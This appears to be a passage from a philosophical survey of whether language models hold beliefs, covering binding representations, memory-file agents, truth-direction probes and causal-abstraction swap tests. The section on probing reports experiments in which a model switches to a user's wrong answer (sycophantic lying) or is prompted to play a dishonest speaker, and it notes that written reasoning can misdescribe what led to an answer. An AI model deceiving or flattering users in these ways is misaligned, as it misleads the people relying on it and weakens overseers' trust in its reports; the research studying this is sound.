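Fodor and McLaughlin also demanded that a network's basic design guarantee systematicity as a matter of natural law, rather than merely allow it. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, pointed out that if they were right, probably no existing connectionist system would have done better than Smolensky's. Their demand is fair if the aim is to explain why *all* human minds are systematic. It is less relevant to whether one trained model has a belief that Jerry loves Paul, since the model may have acquired the right structure through training.

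### Binding in trained language models

Smolensky designed his vectors by hand. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether networks learn similar ones. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the activation vectors of a trained network, whose weights they held fixed. When they replaced the real vector with the one from the formula, small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six items still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

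They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models, they examined the activation vector at the full stop, where earlier work had found a kind of summary of the sentence. The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in these vectors, and more than 90% for three models designed to turn whole texts into vectors.

The formula also explains why probes and edits to activation vectors work. If a vector is a sum of bindings, changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" should shift it by the same amount whatever the verb and object are. A probe for the subject should do roughly what multiplying by *lover* did above. Zhang and McCoy derived both probes and edits from the fitted formula, and these performed about as well as those made in the usual way.

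A good fit doesn't quite establish what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. If the fitted vectors have enough dimensions, a sum of unrelated features, such as actor-as-subject and actor-as-object, would fit equally well. A stricter test would leave out every sentence in which the actor is the object, fit the formula to the rest, and check whether it predicts the vectors for the omitted sentences. The researchers also chose the roles in advance and used only one sentence pattern. Finally, a model may represent "the actor will see the chef" without accepting it.

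Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to reading out whole propositions in 2024. They gave language models short texts saying, for example, that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. Ordinary probes could detect the names and jobs in the text, but not who had which job. The researchers therefore looked for a part of activation space where the vector for a name lies close to the vector for that person's job. By combining this with the ordinary probes, they could decode that Greg is a nurse. The method also worked when they rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish, although it covered only a fixed list of names and properties. In some cases where a malicious instruction led the model to answer wrongly, the decoded propositions still matched the text. A model can thus represent who has which job without that representation determining its answer.

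Simpler networks had already shown a gap between containing a part and using it. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned some of Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests. They used image classifiers and 18 made-up categories, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The networks treated each feature as the same across categories, and the researchers could remove one feature from a representation while leaving the others readable. But the networks failed the causal tests, in which removing a feature should have disrupted exactly the classifications that depended on it. They may have failed because the removal method deleted only information that a linear probe could read. The tests also could not show whether a network distinguishes "Jerry loves Paul" from "Paul loves Jerry", because the categories did not depend on the order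 of their parts.

### Twice, thrice and other failures

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in 2023 that a network could learn human-like compositional skills if it practised on many small languages. For each language, their network saw a few made-up words alongside the coloured dots they stood for, and then had to translate new combinations. One word might stand for a colour and another mean "repeat the preceding colour three times".

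Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined the trained network and were not convinced. Of its 200 test episodes, 179 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. Even so, when they ran each question ten times, the network answered only 41% correctly in its worst episode. It often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". In another episode, it grouped the words of a phrase one way for most colours and another way for a few. This is much more damaging than an ordinary mistake, because it is as if someone could understand "Jerry loves Paul" and "Ada loves Bruno" but took "Ada loves Jerry" to have a different grammar.

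Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities. Their results show this for the network they tested, but it was small and trained on an artificial task, so its failures are weak evidence about the much larger language models of 2026. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own defence of human competence also makes it harder to infer a lack of competence from mistakes. People can barely follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, not a lack of grammar. The same allowance should apply to networks. But limited memory wouldn't explain a change of grammar when only the colour changes, because that doesn't make the phrase longer or more complicated.

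Woydt and colleagues are right that behaving systematically would not settle the matter either. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that *some* network could be systematic, so a reliable way of training networks to be systematic would be a stronger reply to them than a single example. Researchers would still have to look inside a network to find out whether it had sentence-like parts or produced the same behaviour another way.

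### Agents that keep their beliefs in a text file

Some AI systems contain sentences that anyone can read. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a language model and a file, called a "memory stream", that recorded in English what the agent observed, concluded and planned. The program had the model score memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones, then fed these back to the model to produce a plan. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

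*AI Wellbeing* applies three conditions that Fodor set in 1987 for a psychology with beliefs and desires. Such a psychology must have states that can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), these states must have causal powers, and the generalisations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of them. The sentences in the file appear to meet all three conditions, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that these agents have a language of thought, which is English.

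In some respects the file suits Fodor better than any activation vector does. "Jerry loves Paul" contains the word "Jerry" as a separate token, so it passes Fodor and McLaughlin's test. An engineer can add or delete one sentence at a time, which is the independence that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought distributed networks lacked. Inspector Clouseau's problem also becomes easier. If the program had retrieved the sentence about the morning train and left the one about the hotel in the file, only the first could have affected that plan through the file. (If it had retrieved both, one would still have to find out which the model used.)

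But a mental sentence also needs processes that respond to its structure. The program that manages the file mostly copies whole sentences. The language model distinguishes "Jerry loves Paul" from "Paul loves Jerry" and draws conclusions from each, and to do so it has to convert the words into activation vectors. If it doesn't process those vectors systematically, storing English sentences in the file won't make the agent systematic. The question of whether beliefs need sentence-like parts therefore also applies to the model's activation vectors.

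The file also distinguishes belief from desire differently than Fodor does. In Fodor's account, the same sentence can be a belief or a desire, depending on whether it is in the belief box or the desire box. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that a Smallville agent's belief that P is the line "P" in its file, while its desire for P is the line "You desire that P", so the difference is in the wording. Taken literally, "You desire that there be a party" looks more like a *belief* about what the agent desires. It can still lead the agent to organise a party, but only because the model treats lines that begin with "You desire" differently from other lines. To find the desire itself, one would have to look at how the model does this.

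Another difficulty is that the sentences in the file, like the printout about Robin Roberts, get their meanings from people. Fodor wanted mentalese to explain how people understand English, so its symbols could not get their meanings that way. Piccinini notes that some philosophers and psychologists, following Lev Vygotsky, think instead that people learn a natural language and then think in it. The file fits that view better than Fodor's, but it is more like a diary than inner speech. If Ada read in her diary each morning that Jerry loves Paul and planned her dinner parties accordingly, Fodor would look for her belief in what happened in her head after she read the entry.

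The file also leaves out most of what the agent would need to believe. It may not mention that Paris is the capital of France, yet the agent can plan a trip to the capital because that information is already in the model's weights. Suppose an engineer adds the line "Lyon is the capital of France". If the agent then books a train to Lyon to see the French parliament, the line plays much of the causal role of a belief. If the agent still books a train to Paris, the line is a complete sentence in the file, but it isn't guiding the agent as a belief should.

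## Do any internal states of language models play the role of belief?

Engineers can read and edit an agent's memory file line by line, but they can't read an activation vector that way. To look for beliefs in the language model itself, researchers first need a way to tell which of its states amount to accepting a claim.

### Turning the role into tests

People's behaviour is often enough to show what they believe. To find out whether Ada thinks rain is more likely than snow, you can let her choose between a euro if it rains and a euro if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the money and might not want it. But researchers can see every number inside the model, change any of them, and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside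 the model for a "tag", a mechanism by which it marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark to work out what to write.

As with grammatical number, the tag must carry information and the model must use it. For the tag to count as belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the tags mostly match the truth.
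- *Coherence.* The tags fit together. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" should count as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its tag. There should also be tags for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity.* One method of reading the tags works for every subject, from cities to numbers.
- *Use.* The model relies on the tags, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output.

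Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. They also follow the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can't interpret a stranger at all unless we assume that she is right about most obvious things. They considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to check. Requiring accuracy means that researchers can test only settled questions, and settled truths have other things in common besides being true, such as being easy to verify online.

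Coherence captures only part of the link between belief and inference, because it concerns how the tags fit together and not how they came about. A model that had memorised three sentences separately could tag them consistently without inferring any of them from the others. On a causal-role account, Bruno's beliefs about where the parliament sits have to *cause* his belief that Paris is the capital. Accuracy is incomplete in a similar way, because the tags could match the facts without changing in response to new evidence.

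Uniformity, or marking truth the same way across subjects, isn't part of the causal role of belief. Functionalists allow different states to play the same role, and there is no obvious reason why a single system couldn't mark truth one way for claims about cities and another way for sums. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a system would have beliefs in some sense. They ask for uniformity because without it nobody could read the system's beliefs on a new subject.

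Of the four requirements, use comes closest to what beliefs do and is the hardest to test. A belief's effects depend on what the system wants. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two models write opposite things. None of the four requirements involves desire, so a state in a system without desires could in principle meet them all.

### Finding a truth direction and moving along it

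Most researchers have looked for the tag along a line in activation space. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect equal numbers of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each one through the model and record the activation vector at a chosen layer, at the final full stop. By then the model has been able to gather information from the whole sentence.
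3. Subtract the average of all the vectors from each of them.
4. Train a probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, until true statements score high and false ones low. The list of weights is the truth direction.
5. Test the probe on statements it hasn't seen.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler version of step 4 in 2023, taking the average vector for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works:

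```
Paris is in France    (4, 2)    true
Lima is in Peru       (2, 4)    true
Paris is in Peru      (2, 0)    false
Lima is in France     (0, 2)    false
```

The true statements average (3, 3) and the false ones (1, 1), so the truth direction, which is the difference between them, is (2, 2). The average of all four vectors is also (2, 2). To score "Paris is in France", we subtract that average from (4, 2), which leaves (2, 0). We then multiply each component by the matching component of the truth direction and add the results, which gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4. "Lima is in Peru" also scores 4, and both false statements score −4. If the vector for a new statement, "Rome is in Italy", is (3, 4), its score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, and the probe classifies it as true.

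To intervene, researchers run the model on a prompt, stop at the chosen layer, and add or subtract a multiple of the direction. The remaining layers then compute the output from the altered vector. In the example, subtracting (2, 2) from the vector for "Paris is in France" gives (2, 0), which scores −4. The first number minus the second is still 2, the value for Paris, rather than −2, the value for Lima, so the edit changes the truth score without changing which city the vector is about. Researchers then compare the output with that of an unaltered run and, ideally, with the output after an equally large shift in a random direction.

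Marks and Tegmark's intervention, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, used prompts that asked the model whether a statement was true or false, and measured how the shift changed the probabilities of "True" and "False". This tests only whether the model uses the state when giving a verdict, and a model might use a state for verdicts but not for advice. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a broader test. The prompt states that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If shifting the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity led the model to recommend the newspaper, the state would play much more of the role of a belief.

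### The trouble with "not"

Some of the first attempts used only one of the four requirements. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on statements without negations, and the probes scored well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Collin Burns and colleagues relied on coherence instead, training a probe to give consistent probabilities to a statement and its opposite without labels for which was true. This method was also fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because too many other properties are just as coherent. For instance, what most Westerners believe might also form a consistent set.

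Marks and Tegmark then looked for directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. They found that a straight line could separate true statements from false ones, and their probes often worked on new material. But the direction differed between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the difference by proposing two directions. One, t_G, marks truth whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other, t_P, marks truth in affirmative sentences and is reversed in negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the vector that depends on truth is then

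> τ t_G + τπ t_P

In affirmative statements, the t_G and t_P terms always have the same sign, so a probe trained only on these statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. A true negated statement contributes t_G − t_P. The probe gives it a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly when t_G is longer, can't separate true from false when the two are equally long, and reverses the labels when t_P is longer. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can learn t_G alone.

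Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions shifts as a sentence passes through the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, a guessing probe 0.5 and a perfectly reversed probe 0. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

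At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a general fact about how models represent truth.

The early stage looks like a mere association between "Paris" and "France", which a test for belief ought to exclude. The product τπ is 1 both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", since the second sentence is both false and negated. A state dominated by t_P is therefore much the same for both sentences. It seems to represent that Paris and France are related, whatever the sentence claims about them. If any state at this point in the prompt is the model's judgement that Paris is in France, it is more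 likely to be in the middle layers.

Probes also did worse on harder statements. A probe did well on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without counting. Performance dropped as soon as the lists reached three cities. On five-city lists, a probe trained on lists of that length scored only 0.82, and one trained on two-city lists scored 0.57. Similarly, probes did well on sums with one operation and much worse on sums with two or three.

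This may be weaker evidence against truth directions than it seems. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, could answer these questions. If a model can't work out how many of five cities are in Germany, it probably has no belief about the number, so there would be no tag to find.

### One direction or many?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a truth direction found for one kind of statement works for others. It used five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and examples of right and wrong conduct. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

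They also built two tests of honesty. In the first, the model answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again after reading a short biography of a user who claimed expertise in the field and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. In the second, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expected false statements, they reversed the labels and counted true statements as lies. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these tests.

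Neither failure clearly shows that the probes miss the model's beliefs. Someone who changes her answer after hearing from a mathematician with a doctorate may have changed her mind, and responding to such evidence is part of what beliefs do. If the model has also changed its mind, a probe for belief shouldn't mark the new answer as a lie. The dishonest-speaker test is more informative. Because its labels are reversed, a probe that tracked truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would have scored near 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that pretending to be dishonest largely disrupts whatever the probe was reading.

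When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it did about as well on each kind of data as a probe trained on that kind alone. Cho, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with question-answering data in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, but joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

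Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality. They found a direction that worked for all subjects, removed it from the vectors, and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave them five perpendicular directions that each worked for every subject. After removing these and some partly shared directions, they found others that worked well for one subject and hardly at all for the rest. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with Lewis that "belief" names a state only if no other state fits the role.

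A probe can also find a general direction when the model has no common mark for truth. Suppose a model marks truth about cities with the first number in a vector and truth about sums with the second. True statements about cities then have the vector (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true statements about sums have (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates true from false statements on both topics. The joint probe also had to learn from the dishonest-speaker data, where the labels treat false statements as honest. A direction that passes both that test and the ordinary ones can't simply be a truth direction. It may be closer to a mark for giving the kind of answer the situation calls for.

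### Does the model use them?

Ying and colleagues also compared general and specific directions by intervention. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They shifted the model's activations along one direction at a time and measured the change in log P(right) − log P(wrong), where P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Shifts along directions specific to one subject raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while shifts along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

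These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by about 0.93. The shifts mostly raised the probability of answers the model already rated more likely, and had little effect on questions where it rated the wrong answer more likely. The comparison also favours the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements, while the general direction had to cover flattery too. Still, it suggests that the model may not rely on the direction researchers can most easily read in every setting. On a causal-role account, whether the model uses a direction matters more than whether that direction is the same everywhere, so the specific directions are currently the better candidates for belief.

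Cho and colleagues report a larger effect. Steering the model Qwen2-7B along a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers changed how often it gave false answers by 9.1 percentage points. They also erased the relevant part of the activation vectors, after which their probe did no better than chance. They conclude that the model depends on that part, but the result shows only that the probe does. To show that the model does too, they would have to find that its own answers got worse after the same erasure.

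Their opening example is a model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney. On questions that invite common misconceptions, probes told right answers from wrong ones much better than measures based on the model's output. On ordinary questions the two did about equally well. The researchers supplied the answers for the model to read, so the experiment doesn't show that a model knows its answer is wrong when it says "Sydney". Suppose, though, that a model did say "Sydney" while its vector scored the claim as false. If the model also sent a letter for the Australian parliament to Sydney and booked a visitor a flight there, that would count against calling the vector its real belief, because the state behind the answer would have most of the effects of a belief and the state that scored "false" would have few.

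### Reading a system's attitudes from its mechanisms

Chalmers proposes that researchers build something more ambitious than a lie detector, a "thought logging" system that would list a network's propositional attitudes as they occur. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Lewis imagined a similar task in 1974, in which someone who knew every physical fact about a man, Karl, had to work out from those facts what Karl believed and wanted. Nobody can do this with a brain, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about an artificial network.

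Chalmers notes that each current method supplies only part of such a log. Sparse autoencoders can list concepts that nobody thought to look for, but they don't show how the concepts combine into propositions. Jiahai Feng's method of matching names with jobs recovers propositions, but only from a fixed vocabulary. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, often including goals and probabilities, but it can misdescribe what led to the answer. A researcher usually has to supply the proposition for a probe, and training the probe requires knowing whether that proposition is true. A truth direction helps with the first problem because one probe can score many statements, but someone still has to write them.

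It seems realistic to combine these methods into a rough log of what a model accepts about a limited subject, such as who has which job in a story. Goals are harder to log. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probing to them without independent information about what they are. Not knowing a system's goals also makes it harder to be sure what it believes, because the test of use depends on knowing what the system is trying to do. Chalmers is less worried about mentalese, because he thinks a network can have beliefs and desires even if it isn't built around them, and that listing them can still explain what it does.

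In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate whether language models represent the world from whether they have beliefs. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations that encoded one square's state, the network changed its predicted moves to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

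The evidence from Othello-GPT is more convincing than any of the experiments on truth directions, because the content is specific and the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal when a disc changes colour. Nobody can say as precisely what a chatbot should write differently if it stops believing that umbrellas keep people dry. But Othello-GPT seems to choose its moves partly with a collection of narrow rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour less like a thinker's.

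On most theories, beliefs have to combine with desires to produce action, which leaves open whether language models have beliefs. Robert Stalnaker, for example, holds that to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Coding agents seem to fit this quite well. They make plans, run tests and revise the plans when the tests fail, so it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and wanting to meet the user's specification. On the other hand, users set their goals, and many of these agents start each session with no memory of the last, although some keep a memory file, like the agents in the simulated town of Smallville.

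Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and goals. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as acting on one set of goals and beliefs. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varying answers. The second suggestion would also explain the sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues found. But a goal of pleasing the user could explain almost any answer, so this defence needs evidence for the goal other than the answers themselves.

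Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a model's states respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the thinker can revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stop changing after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it could still have active beliefs because it learns from what it reads within a prompt. Some work on truth directions supports this. Stefan Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that placing a premise before a statement can shift a probe's output for that statement. This is a small part of responding to evidence, since it doesn't show that the model gives good evidence more weight than bad.

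Goldstein and Levinstein's general verdict seems right, but some of the evidence for representation doesn't concern the kind that belief needs. A network can represent where the discs are on a board, or that a subject is plural, without separately marking what it accepts as true. In a footnote, they raise the possibility that belief also requires a system of truth tags, and say they have no full answer.

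### A belief, a belief box or neither?

In the worked example, "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in Peru" both scored 4. The score can't be the belief that Paris is in France, because it is the same for Lima. If the score has anything to do with belief, it marks what the two beliefs have in common, and the rest of the vector has to distinguish them. In Fodor's account, what Ada's beliefs have in common is that she stands in the same relation to every sentence in her belief box, and the sentences themselves distinguish one belief from another.

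There are two reasons to doubt that the truth directions found so far mark that relation. One is that Ada's belief box is supposed to contain sentences she isn't thinking about, whereas a truth score exists only while the model is processing a statement. The score is therefore more like a mark on passing judgements than a store of beliefs. This might be acceptable to someone who, like Egan, thinks stored and active beliefs need different accounts.

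The more serious problem is that a belief box should mark what the system accepts as fact, and these directions seem to mark something broader. Ying and colleagues counted it as true that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, and probes trained on empirical facts worked well on such statements. Ada doesn't believe that Frodo carried anything. The model may accept a longer claim, about what happens in the book, but the probes also worked on examples of good and bad conduct, such as a witness saying "I told the jury the correct information". Those were labelled by whether the behaviour was ethical, not by whether anyone had really done it. A direction that marks all of these alike may represent correctness or approval in general.

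Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction depends on what the model is doing with the statement. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they found when the model merely read the statement. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. The change may therefore come from the model preparing to reply, rather than from a shift from entertaining the statement to judging it. A belief should be able to influence the model both when it reads a statement and when it prepares to reply, and neither experiment identifies something that does.

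A probe's score depends on how researchers trained the probe, and there is no agreed measure of a model's confidence to check it against, so a higher score may not mean a stronger belief. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the three main methods of measuring confidence are all unreliable: asking the model how sure it is, seeing how often it repeats an answer, and using the probabilities it gives to words.

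To find a belief box, researchers could present a model with a claim, such as that the French parliament has moved to Lyon, first as reliable news and then as a supposition, and look for an internal mark that appears in the first case but not the second. Adding this mark to the supposition should make the model treat the move as a fact, for example by addressing a letter for the parliament to Lyon. Adding a mark for desire instead should make it look for ways to bring the move about.

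## Can experiments single out one state as the belief?

Suppose researchers found an internal mark that made a model treat the French parliament's move to Lyon as a fact. Lewis's definition would still require them to show that nothing else in the network fits the role of belief equally well. Causal abstraction is the most exact method so far for testing whether a network's states have a proposed role, but it accepts far too many candidates.

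### Swapping states between inputs

The method compares a network with a simple causal model, a short list of variables with rules for computing each one from the others. Researchers match the variables to parts of the network's state, change both in corresponding ways, and check that the network and the model still agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

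The experiment uses a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. For example, the answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. It is "no" for two diamonds and a smile with a frown. A natural causal model of the solution has a variable B1 for whether the first pair matches, a variable B2 for whether the second does, and an answer that is "yes" when B1 and B2 are equal.

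The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. It receives each picture as a 0 or a 1:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)        h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)        h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

output = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)|        (0 means "yes")
```

When the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0, so these two units might carry B1. To test this:

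1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't. The four units are 0, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, or "no".
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0. The first pair doesn't match, and the units are 1, 0, 0, 0.
3. Run the first input again, but replace h1 and h2 with their values from the second run. The units are now 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 0, or "yes".

The causal model predicts this answer, because after the swap neither pair matches. If the model correctly predicts the result of every such swap, it is a causal abstraction of the network, and h1 and h2 together play the role of B1. Researchers could test for belief the same way, by taking a state from a run in which the network reads a news report that the parliament is in Lyon and inserting it into a run without the report.

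Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate units. In a network trained on the picture puzzle, researchers could not find B1 and B2 in any set of units. They found both after rotating the activation space, that is, describing the same vectors along new axes. A computer searches for the rotation that makes the most swaps produce the predicted output. Because the rotation is chosen for passing the test, the result means little unless something limits what the search can try.

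### Why almost any network can pass

Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same puzzle. It stores whether the first pair matches (d1) and the final answer (d2), which it works out from all four pictures in a single step. The output copies d2, and nothing uses d1. The circuit never works out whether the second pair matches, but an observer can define a variable b2 that is "yes" exactly when d1 and d2 agree, and b2 will always be right about the second pair.

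It also passes the swap test. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so d1 is "yes" and d2 is "no". To change b2 to "yes" while keeping d1, the experimenter has to change d2 to "yes". The circuit then answers "yes", as the causal model predicts, but only because the experimenter worked out the answer and wrote it into d2.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something like this is possible in nearly any network. Take any network and any algorithm for the same task. There is some way of mapping the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables that passes every swap test, provided that:

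- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables; and
- the network performs the task correctly.

The tests swap in only values that some actual input would produce. Each vector still determines the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable the algorithm uses. Every output also has a vector that produces it, so the map can turn an altered variable back into a vector that yields the predicted answer.

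The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that can't. In one experiment, language models were given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and had to supply the name "Juana". With a flexible map, even models with random, untrained weights passed 100% of the swap tests. An untrained model can't do this task, so the map must have supplied the ability. Such maps can still be hard to find. For one of the three algorithms tried on the picture puzzle, the search did no better than chance.

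Hilary Putnam had raised a similar worry in 1988. The usual illustration, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) repeats, is a rock that passes through a series of physical states over an afternoon. If we pair each state with a successive state of a chess computer, the rock has played a game of chess under that pairing. The standard reply is that, to play chess, the rock would also have had to respond correctly if its opponent had moved differently. Chalmers added in the 1990s that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system.

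Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because its maps satisfy demands of this kind. Putnam helped to found functionalism, but *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviourism". The theorem illustrates why, because if networks that give the same answers all share every possible inner organisation, requiring a particular one adds nothing to requiring the answers.

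With no limit on the maps between a network's states and an algorithm's variables, experiments could not identify beliefs as separate causes. For example, Inspector Clouseau could conclude that the butler was lying by reasoning about the hotel or about the train. These are two algorithms with the same output, and a researcher could show that a network used either one.

### Do simple maps solve the problem?

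The natural reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, rotations fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task. Later layers can also easily read information that lies along a straight line, which is a reason to favour such maps.

But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that simple maps can also find roles that aren't there. They imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Somewhere else in the same layer, a direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Some made-up numbers show what can happen:

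```
             gender unit    verb direction
the man          −1             −0.5          "is"
the woman        +1             −0.5          "is"
```

Now suppose the map picks out the diagonal along which both numbers rise together. The two subjects differ by 2 on the gender unit and by 0 on the verb unit. The part of this difference along the diagonal is 1 on each unit. Swapping that part from "the woman" into "the man" gives "the man" the values (0, 0.5), and the model writes "the man are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural, although it doesn't.

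A more realistic case comes from the way Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Researchers had suggested that the model keeps track of whether to carry a one. If so, inserting the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation isolated such a state. A slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, isolated one that controlled the tens digit much more reliably, including on sums not used in the search. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition didn't depend on the state, though it doesn't prove that the state was unused, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

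The same thing could happen with a truth direction if it also had a small component along whatever direction makes the model write "True". Moving along it would then change the model's verdicts even if the model never used the truth information. Sutter and colleagues suspect that probes have this problem but did not test it. They offer a useful way to check, which is to see whether unaltered inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. With a genuine feature they do, so "key" lies in the region that produces "is", and "keys" in the region that produces "are". In the false cases, the inputs differ along one direction and the outputs change along another.

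Passing the swap tests also doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a detailed model and a simpler one agree under every corresponding intervention, we can't tell from this alone which part of the detailed model represents which variable.

### Does it help to require success on new cases?

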